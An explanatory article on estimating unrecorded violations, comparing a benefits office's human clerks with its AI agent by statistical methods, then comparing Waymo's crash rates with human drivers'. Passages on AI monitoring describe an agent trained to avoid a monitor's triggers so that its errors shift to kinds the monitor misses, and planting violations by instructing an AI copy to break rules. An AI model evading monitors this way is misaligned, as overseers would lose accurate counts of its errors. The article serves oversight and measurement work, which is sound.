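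Reports made under these laws can alert a regulator to a disaster, but they can't supply a violation rate, because they leave out nearly all ordinary errors and California doesn't require them to state how much work the model did. They also depend on what the company finds. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a developer can limit what California learns about risks from internal use by assessing those risks less thoroughly. It recommends requiring companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they don't benefit from "willful blindness". California's governor has ordered state agencies to propose a broader definition of the incidents that developers must report.

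Human institutions also underreport. Some American hospitals, for example, reported only five of the 15 events they were required to report. A comparison between reported AI incidents and reported medical harm would be hard to interpret because both reporting rates are unknown and the legal thresholds for reporting differ.

### Asking the same question twice

A tester can look for violations by giving a model the same case again with a single detail changed and seeing whether the decision changes. This method works much better on AI systems than on people.

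Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination by sending out job applications that are equivalent except for something like the applicant's name. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent about 5,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Employers called or messaged in response to 9.65% of the résumés with names common among white Americans and 6.45% of those with names common among Black Americans.

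The experiment is strong evidence of discrimination across these employers as a group, but much weaker evidence about any one of them. Each typically received four résumés, and most didn't respond to any. Sending 200 more to the same recruiter would reveal the test, and the recruiter couldn't forget the earlier ones. A paired test of people therefore finds a pattern without identifying most of the individual violations.

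The benefits office could test its agent in ways it couldn't test a clerk. It could take one old claim, change only the claimant's name and process each version many times. Repetition matters because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the agent refused the claim in 12 of 100 runs under one name and 18 of 100 under the other, the difference could easily be chance. Refusal rates of 12% and 18% over 1,000 runs of each version would be very hard to explain by chance. The office could then repeat the test on other claims and with other details, such as an address or a disability.

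A paired test has to use the same version of the agent, with the same instructions, that processes real claims. It finds only the influences that somebody thinks to test. If the agent treats claimants differently because of the school they attended, changing their names won't reveal it. An agent can also pass every paired test and still be inaccurate, for example by underpaying everyone by $90.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that discrimination can be easier to detect and prove when an algorithm is involved than when a person decides alone. An employer can give a respectable reason for rejecting someone, and may not even know the real one. People who build a screening algorithm have to choose explicitly which outcome it should predict, which information it may use and which past cases to train it on. An investigator can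 examine each choice, then run the algorithm with different inputs to see what affects its decisions.

The argument holds only if the company keeps the training data and a record of its choices, and lets investigators inspect them and run the algorithm. Without such access, an algorithm may be harder to examine than a manager, who can at least give evidence in court. The argument is also about algorithms that an organisation trains for one purpose, such as ranking job applicants. An office that buys an agent built on a general language model usually can't see the training data, and no one chose a single outcome for the model to predict. The office can still rerun the agent on altered cases if the supplier keeps the old version available.

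Privacy law can also make discrimination harder to detect. To find out whether real decisions differ by ethnicity or health, an investigator needs data on those traits, and EU law restricts the use of such data. The July 2026 amendment widened the legal basis for using it to detect and correct bias, but companies must show strict necessity, consider artificial or less sensitive data first and delete the data in good time. Orrick points out that the amendment doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

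## Estimating the violations that nobody recorded

The benefits office's log lists 20 errors by the clerks and 80 by the AI agent. The true totals are 200 and 100, but the director can't learn that from the log. To estimate the totals, the office needs to know how many errors its ordinary checks miss. It can find out in several ways, each of which depends on an assumption that can fail.

### Checking a random sample again

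The office can pick claims at random, whether or not anyone has flagged them, and examine them thoroughly:

estimated true rate = violations found in the sample ÷ cases in the sample

If reviewers re-examined 1,000 of the clerks' claims and 1,000 of the agent's, they would find about 20 errors in the clerks' claims and 10 in the agent's. In a *blind re-review*, nobody tells the reviewers whether a person or an AI system did the work, so they can't be stricter with one than the other. They also shouldn't see the result of any earlier check. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests whether AI systems recommend titles that are missing from a catalogue. The people who labelled the titles could see an AI judge's verdict on the form, and the researchers acknowledge that this pulls the labels towards the judge's view.

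With samples of this size, the difference between 20 errors and 10 could be due to chance. Finding 20 errors in 1,000 claims is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.1%. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the office would have to re-examine about 2,300 claims from each side.

Rare violations take far more work to count. Suppose someone invents a document to justify a decision in one of every 10,000 claims, and the director wants to measure that rate. A sample of 1,000 claims would contain no such case about 90% of the time. To find 20 cases, reviewers would have to read about 200,000 claims. At half an hour each, that is 100,000 hours, or a year's work for about 50 people.

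The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has struggled to audit large random samples of tax returns. Bloomquist, Emblom and colleagues explain in *Estimates of the Tax Year 2006 Individual Income Tax Underreporting Gap* that a random sample of about 45,000 returns for 2001 disrupted the agency's normal audits, so it moved to smaller annual samples of about 13,000. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Tax Gap* (2024) that future estimates would rest on about 4,000 returns a year. The work is also slow, and the IRS did not publish its estimate for 2014 to 2016 until October 2022.

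An office can save effort by sampling more heavily where it expects violations and then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. In the IRS's random audits for 1982, returns from people with their own businesses made up 32% of the sample but 11% after weighting, according to Feinstein's *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991).

Suppose software marks 500 of the clerks' 10,000 claims as suspicious. Reviewers examine 250 of these and find 50 errors, which implies 100 among all 500. They also examine 950 of the other 9,500 claims and find 10 errors, which implies another 100. The combined estimate is 200 errors, from 1,200 checks. If the reviewers had examined only suspicious claims, they would have missed half the errors.

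The method fails if the reviewers miss errors too. In an IRS study of 1976 returns, examiners worked without the forms that banks, employers and others send in about people's income. The agency later compared the forms with the audit results. Bloomquist and colleagues report that, of the unreported income that appeared on the forms, the examiners had missed $2.28 for every dollar they found, which means they found only about 30% of it.

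An examiner who has every form may still miss money that is well hidden. After a crackdown on offshore accounts, many Americans admitted to assets they had not reported. Equitable Growth's *Tax evasion at the top of the U.S. income distribution* notes that the IRS had randomly audited hundreds of these people in the preceding years without detecting the offshore evasion. A bigger random sample wouldn't have solved this problem, because the auditors missed the evasion even when they examined the people responsible.

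### Planting known violations

The office can also measure its checks by giving them errors it already knows about. Airport security does this when software adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags. In the benefits office, someone would write decisions that contain errors, mix them with real ones and count how many the ordinary checks find:

detection rate = planted violations found ÷ violations planted

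estimated true total = real violations found ÷ detection rate

Suppose the office plants 100 errors among the clerks' decisions and 100 among the agent's, and the checks find 10 of the clerks' and 80 of the agent's. Dividing the recorded errors by the share of planted errors found gives an estimated total of 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200 errors for the clerks and 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 for the agent. The office has to remove the planted decisions before it pays anyone, and keep them out of the error log.

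The estimate for the clerks is much less certain than the one for the agent. If checks find ten of 100 planted errors, the real detection rate could be from about 5% to 18%, so the clerks' total could be from about 110 to 410. The agent's total would be between about 92 and 113. Planting more errors narrows both ranges.

Planting violations is especially useful when real ones are rare, because the office decides how many to plant. It can test its checks on 100 invented documents without waiting for 100 real ones. To estimate how often real violations occur, though, it still needs to know how many the same checks find in real work.

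The planted errors also have to be about as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose the planted errors are glaring, such as payments $900 too high, and the checks find 40 of the 100 planted among the clerks' decisions. The clerks' estimated total then falls to 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50, and they appear to make half as many errors as the agent instead of twice as many. This mistake is easy to make because people tend to model planted errors on ones that somebody once caught.

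A tester can plant violations by instructing a copy of an AI agent to break a rule and adding the resulting transcripts to the real ones. But the copy may mention the instruction in its written reasoning, which makes the violation easier to spot than a spontaneous one. Even if the tester deletes those passages, the rest of the transcript may look different from that of a spontaneous violation. It is better to plant several kinds of violation, including subtle ones, and report a detection rate for each kind.

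### Comparing two lists

If two detection channels check the same work, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many violations both missed. The method is called *capture-recapture* because biologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a quarter of the next catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake.

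Suppose a monitor finds 60 violations by an agent, staff report 40, and 30 are on both lists. The monitor therefore found 30 of the 40 violations that staff reported, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all violations, its 60 finds imply a total of 80:

estimated total = monitor's finds × staff reports ÷ violations on both lists = 60 × 40 ÷ 30 = 80

| | Staff reported it | Staff didn't report it | Total |
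|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor found it | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Monitor missed it | 10 | 10 (estimated) | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The two lists contain 70 different violations, so both channels missed an estimated ten others. Nobody had to examine any unflagged cases to get this estimate. Doctors are often in a similar position when patients take two screening tests and only those with a positive result get a confirmatory test. Walter discusses this situation in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited to Positive Results*.

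The calculation assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that a violation reported by staff is no more likely than any other to be found by the monitor. This often isn't true, because a blatant violation is easy for both to see. The next table shows what happens when there are 100 blatant violations and 100 subtle ones:

| | Blatant | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 100 | 200 |
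| Monitor finds | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Staff report | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| On both lists | 48 | 1 | 49 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 | 129 |

For all the violations together, the formula gives 90 × 70 ÷ 49, or about 129, but there are really 200. The overlap consists almost entirely of blatant cases, so the monitor seems to catch 70% of violations but actually catches 45%. If there were another 1,000 violations that neither channel could detect, the lists would be the same, so the estimate would still be about 129.

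Estimating blatant and subtle violations separately fixes the problem here, since the two estimates add up to the correct 200. But the estimate for subtle violations depends on a single case that appears on both lists. With two such cases, the estimate would have been 50 instead of 100, and with none, the office couldn't have calculated it.

The estimated total can also be too high. Suppose that in the first example staff don't report 15 of the 30 shared violations because they know the monitor has already flagged them. Staff then report only 25 violations, 15 of which are on both lists, and the formula gives 60 × 25 ÷ 15 = 100 instead of 80. The estimate also rises if staff and the monitor describe one violation so differently that nobody realises it is on both lists. False alarms inflate the estimate too, because they rarely appear on both lists, so each list should contain only confirmed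 violations.

### Correcting for an imperfect test

An office with thousands of flags may not have enough people to confirm them all. It can still estimate the true rate if it knows how often its test is wrong. The recorded rate includes real finds and false alarms, r = dt + f(1 − t). Solving for the true rate gives t = (r − f) ÷ (d − f). Statisticians usually write this in terms of *specificity*, the share of sound cases that the test correctly passes, which is one minus the false alarm rate:

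true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen gave the correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Researchers now apply it to AI judges, models that grade the output of other AI systems. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction for these judges.

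Suppose a test flags 3% of cases and has a sensitivity of 80%. If its specificity is 98%, the true rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or about 1.3%. If its specificity is 99%, the true rate is about 2.5%, nearly double. At 97%, false alarms would account for every flag, and the estimated true rate would be zero.

Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of work. Suppose the office runs its test on 5,000 claims it knows are sound, and the test wrongly flags 100. The false alarm rate could still be anywhere from about 1.6% to 2.4%. The corrected rate could then be from about 0.8% to 1.8%, before allowing for uncertainty about sensitivity.

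The correction matters most when the flag rate is low. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI judge decided whether pairs of reviewers had made similar criticisms of the same scientific paper, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Correcting for those figures reduces a raw rate of 5% to about 2%, but leaves a raw rate of 20% unchanged because missed cases and false alarms cancel out at that rate.

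The formula can produce impossible rates when there are too few labelled cases. For one film catalogue in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The researchers kept the uncorrected rates as their main results. The correction is also unstable for a test that is barely better than guessing. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, sensitivity and specificity then add up to little more than one, so the formula divides by a number close to zero.

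Correction helps even when a test works equally well for both groups. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, a test would flag about 3.6% of the clerks' claims and 2.8% of the agent's. The clerks make twice as many errors but would get only 28% more flags, because most flags in both groups are false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting such rates and giving a confidence interval, and warns that some apparent improvements in AI systems may come from how researchers evaluate them.

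It is riskier to measure a test's accuracy on only the clerks' or the agent's decisions and use the result for both. Suppose the 80% sensitivity was measured on the clerks' decisions, but the test finds only 40% of the agent's errors because the agent explains its bad decisions fluently. Correcting with the 80% figure would then put the agent's error rate at about half its true value. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing one set of measurements for several AI models assumes that the judge behaves the same way on each. Comparing people with AI systems requires the same assumption, which is less likely to hold because their work can look very different. The office should measure sensitivity and specificity separately for the clerks and the agent.

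The detection rate used to correct a flag rate must be measured in the same unit as the flag rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that checked conversations between customers and AI agents that handle transactions. The judge recognised about a fifth of the known defect *patterns*. But the correction needs the share of defective conversation *turns* that the judge flags, which could differ considerably if some patterns occur much more often than others. The researchers therefore treat their corrected figures, three to six times the raw rate, as a rough guide to scale.

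An office that can afford a random sample doesn't have to rely on sensitivity and specificity at all. It can start from the rate that human reviewers find in the sample and use the test only to adjust for luck:

estimated true rate = rate in the reviewed sample + λ × (flag rate in all other cases − flag rate in the sample)

The office chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose reviewers find errors in 2% of a random sample of claims, and the test flags 4% of that sample but only 3% of the rest. The sample probably contained a higher share of bad claims than the rest, so with λ at 0.5, the estimate falls from 2% to 1.5%. If the test is useless, λ should be close to zero, and the estimate then relies almost entirely on the random sample.

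### Inspectors who differ in strictness

Sometimes nobody has checked any case twice, but different inspectors have checked different cases. Suppose the office assigns the clerks' claims at random to two reviewers. One finds errors in 1.6% of claims and the other in 0.4%. Because the assignment was random, both should have received about the same share of bad claims, so the first reviewer detects errors four times as often as the second:

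rate an inspector records = true rate × that inspector's detection rate

This gives the ratio of the detection rates but not the rates themselves. The true rate is 1.6% if the stricter reviewer catches every error, 2% if the reviewer catches 80% of them, and 3.2% if the reviewer catches only half.

*Detection-controlled estimation* extends this idea to cases that nobody assigned at random. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed the method in the late 1980s and described it in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990). An early application, *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), used more than 1,000 reactor inspections to study which plants tended to break the rules and how detection rates varied between inspectors.

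The method fits two equations together. One predicts violations from the characteristics of whoever is being inspected, and the other predicts detection from the characteristics of the inspector. If an inspector finds nothing, either there was no violation or the inspector missed it. In the simplest version, which ignores false alarms, the probability of that result is:

probability of finding nothing = 1 − (probability of a violation × probability of detecting it)

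A computer then searches for the pair of equations that makes the full set of inspection results most likely. If one examiner finds far fewer violations than others do on similar cases, the model attributes the difference to detection. If inspectors find more violations among certain kinds of people, whoever does the inspecting, the model attributes that difference to behaviour.

In a 1991 study, Feinstein applied a version of this to 2,267 random tax audits for 1982 and 3,050 for 1985. In each year's sample, 43 examiners each handled at least 15 returns. Some found understated income on about 25% of their returns and others on more than 90%. After allowing for differences between taxpayers, Feinstein estimated that the average examiner found about half of the hidden income. He therefore estimated total evasion at 1.94 times the detected amount in 1982 and 1.96 times in 1985, with 90% confidence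 intervals from about 1.6 to 2.4.

This implied $47 billion of lost tax from people who filed returns in 1982. The IRS had estimated $46.2 billion by scaling up its audit findings with the results of the 1976 recheck and other special studies. The close match between two different methods is good evidence that the total was roughly right.

Oddly, the model found that examiners detected a slightly smaller share of overstated deductions than of hidden income, although overstated deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to detect. Feinstein took this as a warning about the absolute detection rates, which are harder to establish than the differences between examiners. In one version of the model, the data determine only the product of the violation rate and the detection rate, which is also the problem with the benefits office's log. A possible remedy is to give outstanding examiners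 a set of reference cases and use their results to calibrate everyone else's.

The IRS still uses the method to estimate what a hypothetical best examiner would have found. According to GAO, this nearly doubled the IRS's estimate of the tax lost because individuals underreported their income in 2014 to 2016, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Almost half of the higher figure is therefore tax that no examiner found. IRS officials told GAO that they didn't know whether the adjustment was too large or too small. It is too small if every examiner misses the same things, such as offshore accounts. It can be too large if the strictest examiners report evasion where there was none, because the model then raises the other examiners' results to match.

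Restaurant inspections show how hard it is to separate strictness from detection. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that inspectors who were new to a Florida restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than inspectors making their second visit. Part of the gap arose because new inspectors noticed violations that returning inspectors missed, but inspectors also differed in taste and stringency, and a stricter inspector may record things that others wouldn't call violations.

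*Testing efficacy with detection controlled estimation* (Bradford, Kleit and colleagues, 2001) describes using different inspection technologies in place of different human inspectors, and applies the method to telemedicine. An AI developer could do the same with several monitors, although simpler methods are available when software can review every transcript twice.

### When nobody finds anything

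A check that finds no violations doesn't prove that there were none. The chance of finding nothing in n cases is about (1 − td)ⁿ, where t is the true rate and d the detection rate. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the true rate at which this chance falls to 5%. It works out at approximately:

upper limit on the true rate = 3 ÷ (n × d)

If a check with a 50% detection rate finds nothing in 10,000 cases, the upper limit on the violation rate is 3 ÷ 5,000, or 0.06%, so there could have been up to six violations. A reader who doesn't know the detection rate might assume that the check finds every violation and put the limit at 0.03%.

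Two clean records can therefore provide very different evidence. Suppose the clerks and the agent have each handled 10,000 claims, and the log contains no invented documents by either. If the checks would find 10% of the clerks' inventions and 80% of the agent's, the clerks' true rate could be as high as 0.3%, but the agent's could be no higher than about 0.04%. The limits differ only because the office checks the agent's work more thoroughly, and the director might miss this if the two records look equally good.

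A large number of sessions can't make up for an unknown detection rate. OpenAI's monitor raised no alerts at the highest severity in tens of millions of coding sessions. If the monitor catches half of all violations that severe, there were probably no more than six, but if it catches one in 1,000, there could have been 3,000.

*Catching One in Five* shows how these estimates can go wrong. Its AI judge flagged nothing in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. If the judge had caught a fifth of the defects, the batch would probably have contained no more than about 15. The Rogan-Gladen correction couldn't help, because when the flag rate is zero, its estimate is zero or less whatever the true rate is.

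The limit of 3 ÷ (n × d) also assumes that cases are independent. If a faulty update causes an agent to make the same subtle mistake in hundreds of claims, a monitor that misses one will probably miss them all. A cautious office would test its monitor on the kind of violation it is worried about, and use the lowest plausible detection rate.

### Which methods suit people and which suit AI

| Method | For people's work | For an AI system's work |
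|---|---|---|
| Random re-examination | Suitable, but reviewers may have to reconstruct what happened from thin records | Suitable, and full logs make it cheaper |
| Planted violations | Hard to do often, because staff learn to recognise them | Easy to repeat thousands of times, but planted cases may not resemble spontaneous ones |
| Two overlapping lists | Useful where audits and complaints are separate | Weak if both lists come from monitors built on similar models |
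| Rogan-Gladen correction | Less reliable, because human reviewers vary and get tired | More reliable while the agent and the monitor stay the same, but needs new measurements after an update |
| Detection-controlled estimation | Suitable where many inspectors handle similar cases | Rarely necessary, since several monitors can check the same case |

All of these methods are less reliable when the actor adapts to the detector. Heyes (1994) cites extensive anecdotal evidence that firms make their activities harder for environmental inspectors to examine. A clerk who learns that supervisors check only large payments can be careless with small ones.

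An AI agent can adapt to a monitor through training, without intending to hide anything. Suppose its developer trains it to avoid whatever triggers the office's monitor, and the number of logged errors falls from 80 to 20. The agent may now make only 25 errors, of which the monitor still finds 80%. Or it may still make 100 errors, but mostly of kinds the monitor doesn't recognise, so the detection rate has fallen to 20%. The log shows 20 errors in both cases, but the office misses five in the first and 80 in the second.

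Old planted errors wouldn't reveal the change, because they resemble the errors the agent used to make. A second monitor might not either, if it misses the same kinds of errors. Random re-examination is the most reliable method here, provided the agent can't tell which claims reviewers will pick and the developer never trains it on their findings. The office also needs to repeat its measurements after every update to the agent.

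## Driving: crashes and traffic violations

Driving offers the most developed comparison between people and AI systems because both crashes and miles are counted. It also shows how unequal reporting can reverse the result. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported about 7.4 crashes per million driverless miles on public roads from 2021 to 2024, while police in the same areas recorded about 4.1 per million for human drivers. When researchers excluded Waymo crashes too minor for most people to report, Waymo's rate fell to 1.3.

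### What each side has to report

Police usually learn of a crash only if someone reports it. On its public safety data hub, Waymo cites federal estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage are not reported to police, which implies detection rates of about 68% and 40%. Elsewhere, the hub cites the same federal report but gives 69.7% for unreported damage-only crashes, which would make their detection rate about 30%. Some of the unreported crashes were too small for the law to require a report, since states set a minimum amount of damage, typically $1,000.

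Companies that run driverless cars face a stricter rule. Since 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required them to report crashes if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. At first the order covered any physical contact, so a company had to report a bumper tap that two human drivers would have ignored. In 41% of the crashes Waymo has reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

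NHTSA relaxed the order on June 16, 2025. According to Waymo's release notes on the hub, companies must still report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment. They must also report any crash that causes more than $1,000 in property damage. Below that amount, they must report a property-damage crash only if no other vehicle was involved or the driverless car hit something. For example, Waymo must report a minor scrape if its car hits a parked car, but may not have to if a human driver scrapes a parked Waymo. After this change, Waymo stopped comparing its rate of all property-damage crashes with the human rate, because no human records follow the same rule.

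Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tried to make the two sets of records comparable. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. They read the companies' description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no famous name on its side. They accepted an answer when at least two of the three agreed, and discussed the remaining cases until they settled them.

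Of 736 crashes by all driverless-car companies, including some with a human supervisor on board, 159 (22%) were judged to be worth reporting or possibly worth reporting. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 372 of the 736 and 64 of the 159. Over 50 million miles, its 372 crashes give the rate of 7.4 per million miles stated above, and the 64 give a rate of 1.28. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's rate is 83% higher than the human rate if all its crashes are counted, but 68% lower if only the 64 are counted.

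The judgments are subjective, but Waymo would match the human rate only if about 203 of its 372 crashes were worth reporting, more than three times as many as the researchers counted. When they checked their judgments against the federal data, they found signs of police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had coded as not reportable, 42% of the uncertain ones and 68% of the clearly reportable ones. They concluded that they had probably overestimated how many crashes were reported to the police. But those percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 they counted. Raising Waymo's rate in the same proportion would still leave it 64% below the human rate.

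The mix of cities doesn't explain the gap either. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than the human drivers did, and the recorded human crash rate there is low. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles lowers the human average from 4.06 to about 3.84, which narrows the gap from 68% to 67%.

### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo's analysts mostly avoid judging individual crashes. They choose outcomes that are easier to identify in both Waymo's and human drivers' crash records, and they adjust the human crash rate for where Waymo drives.

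The human baseline starts with police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. The Waymo count excludes Waymo cars that were legally parked and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records wouldn't count those vehicles either.

They then count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A company's record covers its own cars' crashes and miles, so it corresponds to the second rate. Across the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a driverless fleet's rate with the first figure would make human drivers look much safer than they are. The national rate of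 2.1 that Abraham and colleagues set beside the AI Incident Database seems to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles.

The next step corrects for differences in where Waymo and human drivers travel within each city. Taxi passengers mostly travel in dense areas, which have more crashes per mile, so the analysts give more weight to human crash rates in the areas where Waymo drives most. With data up to July 2024, this raised the human benchmark by 18% for crashes in which an airbag deployed and 29% for crashes with an injury.

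Finally, they correct the human injury rate for unreported crashes by dividing it by 0.68, the estimated detection rate. They don't correct the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which are less likely to go unreported because they usually follow a violent impact and are expensive or need medical care. No estimate exists of how many airbag crashes go unreported. If some do, the human airbag-crash rate is too low and the comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo.

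The hub's figures for injury crashes show how much these choices matter. Waymo had 0.67 per million miles:

| Human benchmark for injury crashes | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| With both adjustments (published) | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| Without either adjustment | About 1.99 | About 66% |

The last row assumes that the location adjustment still adds 29%, as it did in 2024. The correction for unreported crashes has no confidence interval and uses a national estimate, which may not fit San Francisco or Phoenix. Without the correction, the gap in Waymo's favor is still 74%, because the police record is a minimum for the human rate.

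### The results so far

An early study of 7.1 million miles found that Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. Jang (2026) reviews this work in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* and reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

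By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and the hub reported these results:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Crash with any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

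The figure for serious injuries is the most striking and the least certain. According to the hub, Waymo had 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about three instead of 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% because of chance alone. Waymo also counts a crash in this group only after it has the police report, and marks it "unknown" until then. If ten more crashes turned out to belong in this group, the reduction would be about 78%.

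The advantage also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected at human rates. For rear-end collisions, it had 88 against 169. All these figures include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault, and even a perfect driver can't always avoid being hit from behind.

### The comparison Waymo took down

Until June 2025 the hub also displayed a comparison of all police-reported crashes. Waymo removed it to focus on the outcomes that matter most for safety, and because California police records systematically miss crashes that damage only property, which makes them hard to compare with records from other states. The results remained available for download.

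IIHS's independent figures support the second reason for no longer displaying the comparison, although removing it invites suspicion. Of the human drivers' crashes that police recorded, 29% involved an injury in Phoenix and 53% did in San Francisco. It is more likely that San Francisco police record fewer minor crashes than that drivers there have fewer. Arizona also requires a report at $300 of damage, while California's threshold is $1,000.

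This affects the comparison with Waymo, as the figures that Teoh and colleagues give for San Francisco show:

| San Francisco, 2022–2024 | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Injury crashes | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% lower |

If San Francisco's police had recorded as many damage-only crashes per injury crash as Phoenix's police did, the human rate for all crashes would have been about 4.4, and Waymo's rate would have been 65% lower than that. The injury figure is based on only five Waymo crashes, so it is less precise than it looks. Still, the 35% figure probably reflects California's records more than Waymo's driving.

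### Insurance claims

Insurance claims can reveal crashes without relying on the police. People have a reason to report a driver who injures them or damages their car, because they can claim money from that driver's insurer. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims per mile for Waymo's cars with those for human drivers in the same areas.

Their first study covered 3.8 million miles. Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims at all. By the rule for clean records, zero claims in 3.8 million miles shows only that the true rate is probably below 0.8 per million miles, even if every injury leads to a claim. In a second study, of 25 million miles, Waymo did have injury claims, but far fewer than human drivers:

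| Human comparison group | Property damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven vehicles | 88% lower | 92% lower |
| Vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% lower | 90% lower |

The second row compares Waymo with people driving recent models, which have features such as automatic braking. These drivers still had many more claims than Waymo did, so Waymo's cars don't do better merely because they are new.

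Claims data may make Waymo look worse than it is. Two drivers may settle a dented door in cash, which would hide human crashes, and a passenger with a sore neck may be quicker to claim against a wealthy company than against a neighbour, which would inflate Waymo's count. Liability claims also depend on who was at fault, while the hub counts crashes whoever caused them, so it makes sense that the percentages differ. Both sources show a large reduction, which is good evidence that police underreporting didn't create it, though Waymo took part in both studies.

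### Comparing crashes without counting miles

The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for IIHS to calculate a crash rate. Jang instead compares the kinds of crashes these companies' vehicles have with the kinds people have, which doesn't require mileage and covers every company that files reports. This comparison can't show who crashes more often, because a fleet with half as many crashes of every kind would have the same mix.

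The study examined 828 driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024, some with a human supervisor on board. It compared those in driverless operation with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. A language model classified each crash by type from the company's description. Jang then used two methods to exclude crashes too minor to appear in police records. One kept only crashes with a significant injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. The other applied a written version of the reasonable-person test. Jang accepted a difference between driverless and human crashes only if it appeared under both methods.

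Two differences between driverless and human crashes passed. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large. Single-vehicle crashes, such as running into a pole, also made up a smaller share, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large. The first result is less certain because the federal data had no information that could be used to check how well the language model recognised these turns, and some of the checks that didn't rely on the model were consistent with no difference.

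In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into someone else about 12 times for every 100 times that someone ran into them. For human-driven cars, the two numbers are equal. One possible explanation is that driverless cars brake abruptly and cause people to hit them. If so, they should be hit from behind more often per mile than human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often, although with only 13 such crashes the difference was not quite statistically significant.

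Jang also found that the choice of which crashes to count can mislead. Severity studies often treat a tow as a sign of a bad crash, but companies tow a driverless car that can't resume driving itself, even when the damage is slight. The full set of 2,450 reports up to 2026 included 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. When Jang counted crashes with any tow, driverless cars appeared to have about ten times the human share of reversing crashes, but the sample had no reversing crashes when only tows of the other vehicle counted.

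### Objections to the comparison

The most obvious objection is that Waymo studies itself. It writes the crash descriptions, measures the miles and runs the hub, and even IIHS used its mileage figures. Jang's results suggest that it matters who writes the descriptions. Damage data showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model recognised only seven of these from the companies' accounts. Companies can also leave out information, as Cruise did when it failed to fully report a crash involving a pedestrian. The robotaxi company suspended operations in 2023 and later agreed to a consent order with NHTSA over the incomplete reporting.

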